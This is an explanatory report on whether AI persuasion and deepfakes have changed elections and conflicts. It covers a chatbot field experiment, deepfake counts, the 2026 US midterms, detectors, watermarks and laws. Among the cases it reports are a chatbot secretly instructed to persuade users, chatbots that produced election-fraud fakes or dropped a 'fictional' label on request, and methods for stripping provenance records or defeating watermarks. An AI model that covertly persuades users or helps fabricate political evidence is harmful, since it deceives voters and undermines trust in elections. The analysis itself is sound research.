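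People who did encounter the arguments were not much more persuaded. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations for participants who received at least one persuasive conversation because of the hidden instruction, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention of a policy is much less persuasive than a sustained argument about it. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would risk losing customers.

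This experiment is most informative about a company that secretly changes its own chatbot. Foreign operators with false accounts have no customers to lose and can start an argument directly. But they have to find people willing to talk to them, while Velez and colleagues paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

In a real campaign, a voter who hears one side's case from a chatbot in September may also hear the other side's from friends, television and a different chatbot before voting in November. A follow-up after a month captures some of this, but the participants were not living through a campaign in which both sides used AI to answer each other.

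Field studies suggest that conventional campaigns change few votes. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who analysed 49 field experiments in 2018, concluded that the best estimate for the persuasive effect of campaign contact in American general elections was zero. That average included canvassing by people, who can hold a conversation as AI can. Campaigns persuade more people when voters know little about a subject, such as an obscure ballot measure, and AI probably would too. In Lin's experiments, AI had a larger effect on support for a Massachusetts measure to legalise psychedelic drugs than on the presidential race.

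Defenders of the more worrying view reply that an operator can repeat AI conversations at little cost. If each conversation permanently persuaded 1 percent of the people not yet persuaded, ten conversations with each person would persuade almost 10 percent.

Repetition did not have this effect in the field experiment. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys also showed no clear build-up. However, these were brief mentions, and nobody in these experiments repeated a full argument with the same person over several weeks, so the reply remains plausible but untested.

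Computing is also only part of the cost. Suppose a conversation costs 5 cents to run and one in a hundred produces a lasting change of vote, so each changed vote costs $5. If the operator also had to spend $2 on advertising for every person who agreed to talk, the cost per changed vote would rise to $205, nearly all of it spent on finding willing listeners. A government could still easily afford that for a few thousand votes.

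### How many votes could it change?

A simple calculation shows how these obstacles combine:

votes changed = voters × share reached × share who change × share who stay changed

Suppose there are 1 million voters. AI conversations reach 5 percent of them, 3 percent of those people change their choice, and a third stay changed until they vote. The result is

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.03 × ⅓ = 500 votes

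If all 500 people switch from one leading candidate to the other, the margin changes by 1,000 votes, or 0.1 percentage points. The 3 percent is slightly below the one in 25 that Rand reported for the United States, and the one-third figure comes from the follow-up a month later. The 5 percent is a guess and probably too high, since it requires 50,000 people to have a real political discussion.

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

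| Input | Original value | Range | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 5% | 0.5% to 20% | 50 to 2,000 |
| Share who change | 3% | 1% to 10% | 167 to 1,667 |
| Share who stay changed | One-third | 10% to 100% | 150 to 1,500 |

The total ranges from 5 votes, with every input at its lowest value, to 20,000, with every input at its highest. The highest value for persistence is realistic only if the conversation takes place just before the vote, when reaching a fifth of the electorate would be very difficult.

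A rival campaign would reduce the total further. If it reached 4 percent of voters with equally persuasive conversations, the net gain would fall from 500 votes to 100. The total would also halve if half the people reached already supported the candidate and only opponents could switch.

Whether such numbers matter depends on the election. This table applies the original assumptions, including that 3 percent of people change, to three close contests. It then raises that share to 10 percent, the figure from Canada and Poland.

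| Presidential election | Votes cast | Winning margin | Change in margin at 3% | Change in margin at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2000 | 6.0 million | 537 | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| Georgia, 2020 | 5.0 million | 11,779 | 5,000 | 17,000 |
| Poland, 2025 | 20.8 million | About 370,000 | 21,000 | 69,000 |

Under the original assumptions, an operator could have reversed the result in Florida, which decided the presidency. Reversing Georgia's result would have required the higher figure. Poland's election was close by ordinary standards, with a margin of less than two percentage points, but even at the higher figure an operator would have had to reach more than a quarter of all voters to reverse it. An operator also cannot know in advance which election will come down to 537 votes, and many ordinary things could change a result that close.

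An effect of this size would be nearly impossible to detect afterwards. Opinion polls commonly have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, while 500 switched votes in a million change each candidate's share by 0.05 points. A simple randomised trial across a whole electorate would need roughly 16 million people in each group to detect a change that small reliably. Among people who had talked to the AI, where the lasting change is 1 percent, about 39,000 in each group would be enough.

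## What has synthetic media done in real elections and conflicts?

Synthetic media is now common in elections and wars, and American campaigns spent heavily on showing it to voters in 2026. Nobody has shown that it decided a national election or changed the course of a war. Most of the evidence concerns how many fakes circulated and how many people saw them, and very little of it measures their effect on beliefs.

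### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Romania

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. He and the journalist both said it was fake, but Slovakia restricts campaigning just before a vote, which made the recording harder to rebut. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's Smer by about five percentage points, and some commentators blamed the recording. If it changed which party came first by moving voters directly from Šimečka to Fico, about one in eight of Šimečka's supporters must have switched. That is possible but unlikely, and nobody measured how many voters heard the recording or believed it.

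In January 2024, thousands of Democrats in New Hampshire received an automated call, arranged by a political consultant, in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin announced that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. She won with 63 percent of the vote.

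Romania's case had far greater consequences. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, came first in the opening round of the presidential election with 23 percent of the vote. Twelve days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Its reasons included undeclared campaign funding and non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI.

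The intelligence documents that Romania declassified before the ruling mostly describe simpler methods, including about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote, paid influencers, and cyberattacks on election systems. They don't attribute Georgescu's votes to a deepfake. AI may have helped run the accounts or write comments, but the public evidence doesn't show how much. Snoop, a Romanian investigative outlet, later reported that a rival party had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping him. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone.

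Romania is therefore weak evidence that AI can win an election, but much better evidence that suspected manipulation can lead to one being overturned. The election was rerun in May 2025 without Georgescu, whom the authorities had barred from standing. This outcome would have suited an operator who only wanted Romanians to distrust their elections, whether or not the TikTok accounts had affected the vote.

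### What reviewers found after 2024

Most reviewers concluded that the fakes people had feared in 2024 either were few or had little effect. VICE reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's European elections. A report hosted by the Social Science Research Council goes further, stating that generative AI did not change the outcomes of US elections. No one could have established this, because small effects are so hard to detect.

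People spreading disinformation in 2024 also had simpler methods than AI. According to PolitiFact, they still relied mainly on staged scenes and on real images with false descriptions. In October 2024, for example, a video appeared to show someone destroying ballots marked for Donald Trump in Pennsylvania. Its makers had used people and props, and American intelligence agencies attributed it to Russia.

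Much of the political AI content was not deceptive. A Knight First Amendment Institute analysis of 78 election deepfakes found no intent to deceive in half of them. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed what he wanted to say, had an AI clone of his voice speak it, and told voters he was doing so. In Indonesia, the Golkar party used AI to make a video of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. Viewers would have known he was dead. NPR (2024) notes that Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, was soon elected president, but that does not show that the video helped.

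Researchers at Brookings, a Washington research institute, argued that too little data was available to support either the predictions of disaster or the later verdict that nothing had happened. This seems right for effects on beliefs and votes, but less so for the number of fakes in circulation, which researchers can count.

### How common were deepfakes in Canada's election?

Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) made the most careful count in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*. They collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, which included election day on the 28th. On X, they searched for words such as the party leaders' names and left out reposts and accounts with fewer than 100 followers. They use "deepfake" for any AI-generated image, including jokes and artwork that would deceive nobody.

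The researchers used a detector trained on more than five million images to separate real images from synthetic ones. In a test on 1,220 images from the same platforms, it correctly identified 99.2 percent of the real images but only 77.9 percent of the synthetic ones. One language model then classified what each flagged post was meant to communicate, and another estimated the poster's politics from their five most recent posts.

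The detector flagged 5.9 percent of the images as synthetic. If its error rates held across all the images, it missed about 2,700 synthetic images and wrongly flagged about 1,400 real ones, so the true share was probably closer to 6.6 percent. The errors matter more on Bluesky, where the detector flagged so few images that about a third of those it flagged may have been real.

| Platform | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts | Unknown |
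|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6.4% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Bluesky | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| All, including Reddit | 3.9% | 9.2% | 5.0% |

Right-leaning accounts seem more than twice as likely as left-leaning ones to post synthetic images, but part of this gap comes from the platforms they use. Most right-leaning accounts were on X, where everyone posted more AI images, while most Bluesky accounts were left-leaning. On X alone, the right's rate was about one and a half times the left's, and on Bluesky it was slightly lower.

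Synthetic images made up 7.9 percent of the image posts on X but received only 0.5 percent of the views, so the average synthetic image got about 6 percent as many views as the average real one. Livernoche and colleagues classed just under half of the synthetic images as benign or non-political, and the politically harmful ones received 0.1 percent of views. The accounts that posted the most deepfakes usually had small followings, which fits the difficulty foreign operators have had in finding readers.

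Realistic fabrications, such as pictures made to look like news photographs, were less common but drew more views than defamatory or hateful images. Livernoche and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from a few credible fakes rather than large numbers of them. Their data only partly support this, because people can view a picture without believing it. They also did not study video, or platforms such as TikTok and WhatsApp, where a fake could reach many people without being counted.

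### The 2026 American midterms

American campaigns began using synthetic media in earnest in the 2026 midterms, two years after the so-called AI election. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cites a count by the journalism institute Poynter that puts spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. The ratio is large mainly because campaigns had spent almost nothing before. AI ads accounted for less than 3 percent of all midterm advertising spending, which had passed $7 billion by 29 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026).

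The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted the ads as the campaign went on. According to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), researchers looked for them by following news reports, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer, and watching for images that seemed synthetic.

| Count in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them | Share with an AI disclaimer |
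|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 48% |
| To 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| To 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% |

The May disclaimer figure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. Disclosure then became much rarer. Of the 56 ads that the researchers added between early September and 11 October, at most about nine carried a disclaimer. The real proportion was probably lower, because AI ads with disclaimers are easier to find than those without. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that the ads ran in 34 states and that the total is almost certainly an undercount.

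These totals measure how widely campaigns used AI, but they are a poor guide to how often campaigns deceived anyone. The count includes both ads with invented speeches and ads in which AI only replaced stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The money is what campaigns paid to show the ads, so one expensive television spot with a synthetic background could add more to the total than dozens of cheap deepfakes.

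Republicans paid for 81 percent of the ads found by 11 October and Democrats for 12 percent. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters were more likely to accept such ads because their leaders had praised AI. Republican candidates also used AI against each other. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that in January, Senator John Cornyn of Texas posted a fake video portraying a primary opponent, Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog", without disclosing that it used AI.

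The best-known examples come from the Texas Senate race. An ad for the Republican, Ken Paxton, showed a synthetic version of the Democrat, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a monologue on God and gender that he never delivered. PolitiFact found that other clips showed him reading aloud posts he really had written on X, though he had never made the recordings. Fact-checkers can quickly reject the monologue, but the readings are harder to deal with because Talarico did write the words.

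Talarico made the fakes part of his own campaign. In one ad he walked among television sets playing the attacks on him and said he didn't need AI because the truth about Paxton was bad enough. Another carried the label "Made by humans, not AI", according to Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. Polling gave the strategy some support. In a survey Greenwood cites, 95 percent of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. But people can still be influenced by a tactic they disapprove of, and in earlier experiments deepfakes hurt politicians even when viewers knew they were fake.

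NPR titled its report on the ads, published after heavy Republican losses, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). The losses rule out the idea that AI ads could rescue a party in a bad year, but they cannot show that the ads had no effect. Talarico won, for example, but he might have won by more without them. Republicans also bought most of the ads and had a bad election for many other reasons, so we can learn almost nothing about AI's effect by comparing the parties' results.

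Synthetic media in the 2026 midterms was mostly domestic, and viewers could usually tell which campaign or group was behind an ad, even when they could not tell that the footage was synthetic. The Iranian operation, by contrast, hid behind seven invented writers. OpenAI exposed those writers a month before the vote, but could show only what they had published and where, not whether they changed any votes. Even less is publicly known about foreign operators who ran open-weight models.

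Chatbots may also have had few opportunities to persuade voters. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election. Jonathan Nagler of New York University examined collections of real conversations and found that people mostly asked for facts, such as the date of the vote, and much less often for advice on whom to choose. The chatbots answered practical questions about voting correctly about 92 to 95 percent of the time, though a wrong answer could cause someone to lose their vote.

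### Sudan: fake recordings and real ones

Sudan's army and a paramilitary group called the Rapid Support Forces have been at war since April 2023. People there have far fewer ways to find out what is true than voters in Texas, who could check an ad against a free press. Eilaf Mohamed's study *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* found that most false content in Sudan was still ordinary text or real footage with a false description. But several synthetic recordings also spread, including one that used a clone of former president Omar al-Bashir's voice to criticise the country's military leaders.

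In March 2024 a news presenter posted a recording on X in which the commander of Sudan's army, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators found it was AI-generated. Mohamed classified 106 of the most-liked comments and found that 82 percent expressed distrust and 9 percent accepted the post.

The 82 percent overstates how well commenters spotted the fake, because Mohamed counted a comment as distrustful if it rejected either the recording or the story around it. The most common reason people gave was distrust of the presenter, and suspicion of AI made up only about a tenth of the reasons. Some commenters believed the recording, but their political loyalty led them to defend what they thought al-Burhan had said. They argued that the army should use the houses before the other side bombed them.

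The same habit can lead people to reject genuine recordings. After rumours spread that Hemedti, the commander of the Rapid Support Forces, had died, some Sudanese dismissed real footage of him as AI-generated. When the politician Mubarak Ardol called a genuine recording of himself a deepfake, however, only about 2 percent of the commenters believed him. Ardol was unpopular, so his critics had good reason to accept the recording. A politician with loyal followers might have convinced many more people.

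Synthetic media can become disinformation even if its makers don't deceive anyone. In March 2024, members of the public used AI to make a recording that portrayed Hemedti conspiring with civilian politicians before the war. People knew at first that it was AI-generated, but others later shared it as real, and Sudan's national television promoted it.

Mohamed's sample is small, covers only X, and over-represents comments that other users liked. It is good evidence of how politically active people justify their reactions, but it cannot show what most Sudanese believed or whether any recording affected the fighting.

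### Other wars and crises

Fakes about international crises have reached far more people than the Canadian ones did. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a deepfake showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting that Pakistan had lost two aircraft. It got about 700,000 views, and some Indian news outlets repeated the claim. A month later, during the war between Israel and Iran, the BBC's verification team found that the three most popular fake videos together had more than 100 million views. In January 2026, after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, a synthetic picture of him in custody spread widely before the public had seen a real one.

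Conflicts probably suit fakes better than elections do, because millions of people suddenly want pictures of something that few cameras recorded, and governments may be withholding what they have. In an ordinary campaign, a fake competes with plenty of real footage of the candidates. View counts can overstate how many people a fake deceives, since one person may watch it several times and many people watch because they find it ridiculous.

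None of these fakes is known to have changed a military decision. Commanders can consult radar, satellites and their own officers, so a video on social media is rarely their best source. Civilians deciding whether to flee a city have much less information. The Maduro picture probably did little harm because it illustrated something that had happened. A picture of an attack that never took place could be more dangerous, even if far fewer people saw it.

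### Were the fears exaggerated?

People who think the fears were exaggerated have the stronger case about elections so far. Many experts predicted that convincing fakes would deceive large numbers of voters. The tools became cheaper and better, and campaigns bought AI ads in 34 states, but no one has identified a national result that the fakes changed. Older methods of deception also still work well enough that AI adds little.

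A competing interpretation is that fakes do their harm gradually, by teaching people to doubt everything. Ridout worries that voters will say they no longer know what to believe and are "not going to believe anything". *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports the same concern among other experts, and Bode and Groome describe election officials who regard public trust as their most valuable asset. NPR quoted someone who thought AI had caused "a general polluting of the information ecosystem" in 2024. View counts and election results can't refute this interpretation, because people may lose confidence in genuine footage without ever believing a fake or changing their vote.

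But an effect isn't real just because it is hard to measure, and trust in politicians and news organisations was falling in many countries long before anyone could generate a video with AI. People who believe in cumulative harm need to say what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

One useful test would follow the same people for several years and regularly show them both real and fake clips. Suppose they start by accepting 80 percent of the real clips and 50 percent of the fakes. If they later accept only 30 percent of the fakes but still accept 80 percent of the real clips, they have become better judges. If their acceptance of real clips has also fallen, to 60 percent, they have become more suspicious of all clips. A survey that asked only whether people trusted online video would show trust falling in both cases, so researchers could not use it to distinguish them.

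Researchers would also need a comparison group, since a scandal or a war could make everyone more suspicious. A platform could show randomly chosen users much less synthetic content for a year. If the harm is cumulative, the other users should lose more confidence in real clips, and the gap should widen over time. If the fears are exaggerated, both groups should have about the same confidence in real clips. To study effects on votes, researchers could compare neighbouring counties that receive different television stations, one showing many AI ads and the other showing conventional ads with the same message.

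Both tests can be done with existing technology. The first needs years of funding, and the second needs a reliable list of which ads used AI, which is hard to compile when most campaigns do not disclose it. The platform experiment depends on companies that may not want to learn or publish the result.

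## Do labels, detection and laws limit political fakes?

Labels, detectors and laws can restrain people who use mainstream AI tools and have something to lose in court. They do much less to restrain a foreign operator who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. Viewers can't compensate by looking more closely. American adults recognise about 71 percent of pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as AI-made, but only 54 percent of those from generators released since 2025, according to Das in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*.

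### Signed records and watermarks

A provenance record shows where a file came from. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera that follows it computes a fingerprint of each picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. The camera then uses a secret key to sign the fingerprint and details such as the time and the device. Editing programs add their own signed entries. Anyone can check that the signatures are genuine and that the fingerprint still matches the picture.

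Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) point out in *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* that people can defeat the system by stripping out the provenance record or re-recording the content. A screenshot doesn't include the record, and someone who photographs a fake on a screen with a signing camera gets a valid signature for a scene that never happened. A missing record proves little, because most genuine pictures don't have one either. Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) add in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* that these tools verify a file's source and integrity, not its truth. Someone can still caption a correctly signed photograph of an old riot as a scene from this year's election.

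A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive a screenshot. In a simplified version, the generator makes 10,000 spots very slightly lighter or darker, following a secret pattern, and the detector counts how many spots match the pattern. In an ordinary picture, about 5,000 would match by chance, with a standard deviation of 50. If the watermark raises the count to 5,500 and compression then destroys half of the excess, 5,250 spots still match. Fewer than one in a million ordinary pictures would have that many matches. Real systems such as Google's SynthID are more complex, but they also spread a faint signal through the whole image.

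An operator can weaken a watermark by having another model redraw the picture, or avoid it by using an open-weight model with the watermarking switched off. A forger might also copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to discredit it as AI-generated.

A detector may also recognise only its own company's watermark, so a journalist with a suspicious picture might have to try a dozen tools. In August 2026, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 providers and found that seven had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the available detectors recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

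### Detectors and false alarms

Other detectors look for traces that generators leave by accident, such as unnatural patterns of fine detail. Developers train these detectors on large collections of real and synthetic images. The detectors work without the cooperation of the generator's maker, but they may miss fakes from a new generator that leaves different traces, and compressing an image can erase the traces.

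Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. The share of its alarms that are right is

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where s is the share of fakes it catches, f is the share of real images it wrongly flags, and b is the share of all images that are fake. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real images, and 1 percent of images are fake. Out of 10,000 images, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 real ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16 percent, are right.

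A platform that automatically removed everything this detector flagged would delete five real images for every fake. The same detector is far more useful to a fact-checker who examines only suspicious images. If 30 percent of those are fake, about 89 percent of its alarms are correct. Reducing false alarms also helps a great deal. The detector in the Canadian election study caught 78 percent of synthetic images and wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of real ones, so about half of its alarms would be correct even if only 1 percent of images were fake.

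### The Brennan Center's tests

In the Brennan Center's 2026 tests, chatbots rejected false claims about elections much more reliably than they recognised fake pictures. The researchers posed as people sympathetic to familiar conspiracy theories, such as rigged voting machines, and questioned six chatbots. All six disputed every theory, even under repeated pressure. But half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers. In one answer, Claude rightly rejected the idea that bribing a single election worker could rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

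The chatbots had years of published rebuttals of these theories to draw on, which they would not have for a new fake. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that the AI summaries above search results debunked false narratives less often than chatbots did. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk them most of the time.

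The same researchers got convincing election fakes from every tool they tried. They also asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for generating false evidence of election fraud. Most refused, but Grok wrote them, with a note that its rules did not list election disinformation as a disallowed activity. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake government memo only if it was marked as fictional, but a faster version then removed the mark on request.

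*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one company showed real safety improvements when the researchers repeated the image tests on six generators in October. That company was apparently OpenAI, since Ahmed describes ChatGPT answering the same requests with cartoons. Google's Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. These tests are good evidence of what a determined user can obtain, but they don't show how many people try.

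The researchers then showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had generated themselves, and some credited the fakes to real photographers. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots did little better after California began requiring hidden labels in AI images, because most did not look for the labels. Norden told Hendrix that Gemini was the exception. It read the hidden data, improved its answers, and advised users to check other sources.

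### Do warnings work?

A warning can greatly reduce a deepfake's influence without removing it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 673 people in total. In the second, 275 Americans watched a video of a fictional local official admitting to taking a bribe, which was either a real recording of an actor or a deepfake. Before watching, they received no warning, a general warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. They then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

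| Warning | Average guilt rating after the deepfake | Average guilt rating after the real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

A control group, which could not hear the confession over background noise, gave an average rating of −0.29. Compared with that group, the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning, so a little over a third of its effect remained. The deepfake influenced even participants who said they believed the warning.

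The setup may explain some of the remaining effect. The official was fictional and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond the video, so they may have assumed that the story was meant to be about a guilty man. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave 1,250 people in Britain much more information about a fictional hit-and-run. Some then watched a deepfake witness accuse a local politician. A specific warning again reduced the video's effect but did not eliminate it. However, the warning called the content only "likely to be false", so viewers had some reason to give the accusation weight.

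Warnings also depend on trust in whoever issues them. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found that a warning did not help people see a video's flaws for themselves, so they may dismiss the warning as politically biased. Viewers also have to notice the warning. A Republican committee's deepfake of Talarico reading his old posts had "AI Generated" in tiny letters in a bottom corner, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Most of the AI ads researchers found in the midterms carried no disclaimer, and a viewer used to seeing labels might take an unlabelled fake for real.

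A label that says only that content is AI-generated can also mislead, because AI can produce accurate content. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a nationally representative British experiment in which people thought a text was less accurate when it carried such a label. A campaign that labelled a true statement could therefore seem less credible than one that hid its use of AI.

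### Three legal approaches

Legislators have mostly chosen to make AI companies label their output, to make campaigns disclose fakes, or to ban some fakes outright.

| Place | Main rule | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI companies must make their output detectable, and professional users must disclose deepfakes | Disclosure from 2 August 2026; detectable output by 2 December 2026 at the latest |
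| California | Large AI companies must put hidden labels in images, video and audio, and offer a free detector | From 2 August 2026 |
| More than half of US states | People must label, or not distribute, deceptive fakes of candidates | Often only in a set period before an election |
| Singapore | Nobody may publish realistic fakes of candidates as online election advertising | From the formal start of an election until polls close |

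For satire, the EU's AI Act requires only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. It also exempts people who make deepfakes for personal, non-professional purposes, so a voter who makes one as a hobby has no duty to label it.

California's labelling law covers companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that lawmakers are already considering changes. The United States has no equivalent national law. As of mid-2026, neither chamber of Congress had considered rules on AI-generated images outside sexual abuse, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*.

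American laws aimed at the fakes themselves conflict with strong constitutional protection for political speech. In 2024 California banned people from knowingly spreading deceptive fakes of candidates close to an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. The law allowed labeled parody, but the required label would have filled his entire screen.

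A federal judge blocked most of the law that October. MultiState's *AI Policy Overview California* quotes him defending the exchange of ideas as "so vital to American democratic debate". He struck the law down in August 2025. He also struck down a related law that required large platforms to remove or label such fakes, because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. These rulings did not cancel other states' laws, but similar bans are open to the same challenge.

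Singapore's ban applies to fakes made by any method, which is sensible because traditionally edited videos did as much damage as deepfakes in Dan's experiment. Individuals can be jailed for up to a year, and platforms that ignore an order to remove a fake can be fined up to S$1 million. But the ban protects only candidates. Abbas and colleagues mention a video of Lee Kuan Yew, the country's first prime minister, that circulated before the 2025 election. The ban would not have covered it because he died in 2015.

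### Have the laws had any effect?

Nobody has shown that any of these laws reduced deception in an election. Abbas and colleagues compiled 409 laws, proposals and policies on false or harmful online information, but found only limited evidence of their effects. Singapore has held one general election under its ban. If few fakes circulated during it, the ban might have deterred people from making them, or few people might have wanted to.

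Singapore's broader law on online falsehoods has a longer record. By July 2026 officials had issued 146 correction directions in 92 cases. Most required people to publish a correction beside the original claim. The figures don't measure how many readers saw or believed the corrections. Officials have also used the law repeatedly against a small number of people and organisations, which has raised concerns about selective enforcement.

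Enforcement can take much longer than a campaign. The European Commission opened proceedings against X under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later. That fine concerned misleading account verification and poor access to data, not deepfakes.

Loth and colleagues asked 54 experts to rate five countermeasures from 1 to 7. Government regulation averaged 5.24, digital watermarking 5.20, media literacy 5.07, platform enforcement about 5, and technical detection 4.57. The uncertainty intervals of the top four overlapped. With so few respondents, the average for regulation is uncertain by about 0.4 points either way, which is more than the gaps between those four. Regulation received the most votes for "most effective" (30 percent), but also 15 percent of the votes for "least effective".

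Only 11.9 percent of the invited experts took part in the survey, and none of them were based in Africa or Latin America. People already worried about disinformation may have been more likely to respond. The survey also ended in March 2026, before the European and Californian labelling duties began. The survey is stronger evidence that experts disagree about priorities than that regulation works best.

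### When suspicion does harm

Some critics object that warnings teach people to distrust everything, including the truth, and the evidence supports this concern about general warnings. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a general warning made viewers less convinced even by the real confession. Spearing and colleagues cite several other studies in which general warnings did little or nothing to help people detect deepfakes and often reduced trust in all content.

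Because most content is real, even a small increase in suspicion can do more harm than good. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clips are fake, and someone would believe all 1,000 without a warning. If a general warning leads them to reject half of the fakes and 5 percent of the real clips, they avoid five fakes but reject about 50 real clips. The warning could still be worthwhile if the average fake did much more harm than the average real clip did good, but it would also help politicians dismiss genuine recordings.

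Specific warnings avoid much of this harm when they are correct. In 2025, Utah's lieutenant governor warned voters about an AI-generated image of false election results posted before the polls closed, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). The warning gave voters a reason to doubt that image without casting doubt on all election results. But a mistaken or malicious warning can discredit real evidence. Viewers were more likely to think the real confession was fake when Clark and Lewandowsky falsely labelled it a deepfake than when they gave a general warning.

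Provenance records could help people confirm that footage is genuine, but they could also make footage without them look suspicious. A witness to an attack may have only an old phone that cannot create a record, or may remove the record to avoid being identified.

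## Could hacking or disinformation set off a larger catastrophe?

Without AI, propagandists helped to spread a genocide in 1994, and a hoax caller put a nuclear-armed state on alert in 2008. AI mostly helps with the early steps towards a larger disaster, such as making a convincing forgery or getting into a network. Most of the remaining safeguards come later, when somebody has to act on the forgery or turn the stolen access into a destructive attack.

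### From propaganda to mass violence

The best-measured case is Rwanda, where Hutu extremists took over the government in April 1994 and organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. RTLM, a popular radio station with close ties to the extremists, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them. It also made clear that the government would not punish the killers.

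In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much of the violence the station caused. He used terrain maps to work out how much of each of 1,065 villages could receive its signal, then compared villages in the same district, allowing for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. A simple comparison of places with good and bad reception could have been misleading, because the station's founders may have put its transmitters where people were already hostile to Tutsis. But Rwanda's many hills can block the signal to a village regardless of what the villagers think. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, about 510,000 across the country.

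His basic equation was

log(h) = βr + other factors

where h is the number of people prosecuted in a village, r is the share of the village with reception (from 0 to 1) and β is the station's effect. He estimated β at about 0.5, which means that a village with full reception had 62 to 69 percent more participants than a similar village with none. The national effect was much smaller because most villages had little or no reception. He attributed 9.9 percent of participation, or about 51,000 people, to the broadcasts.

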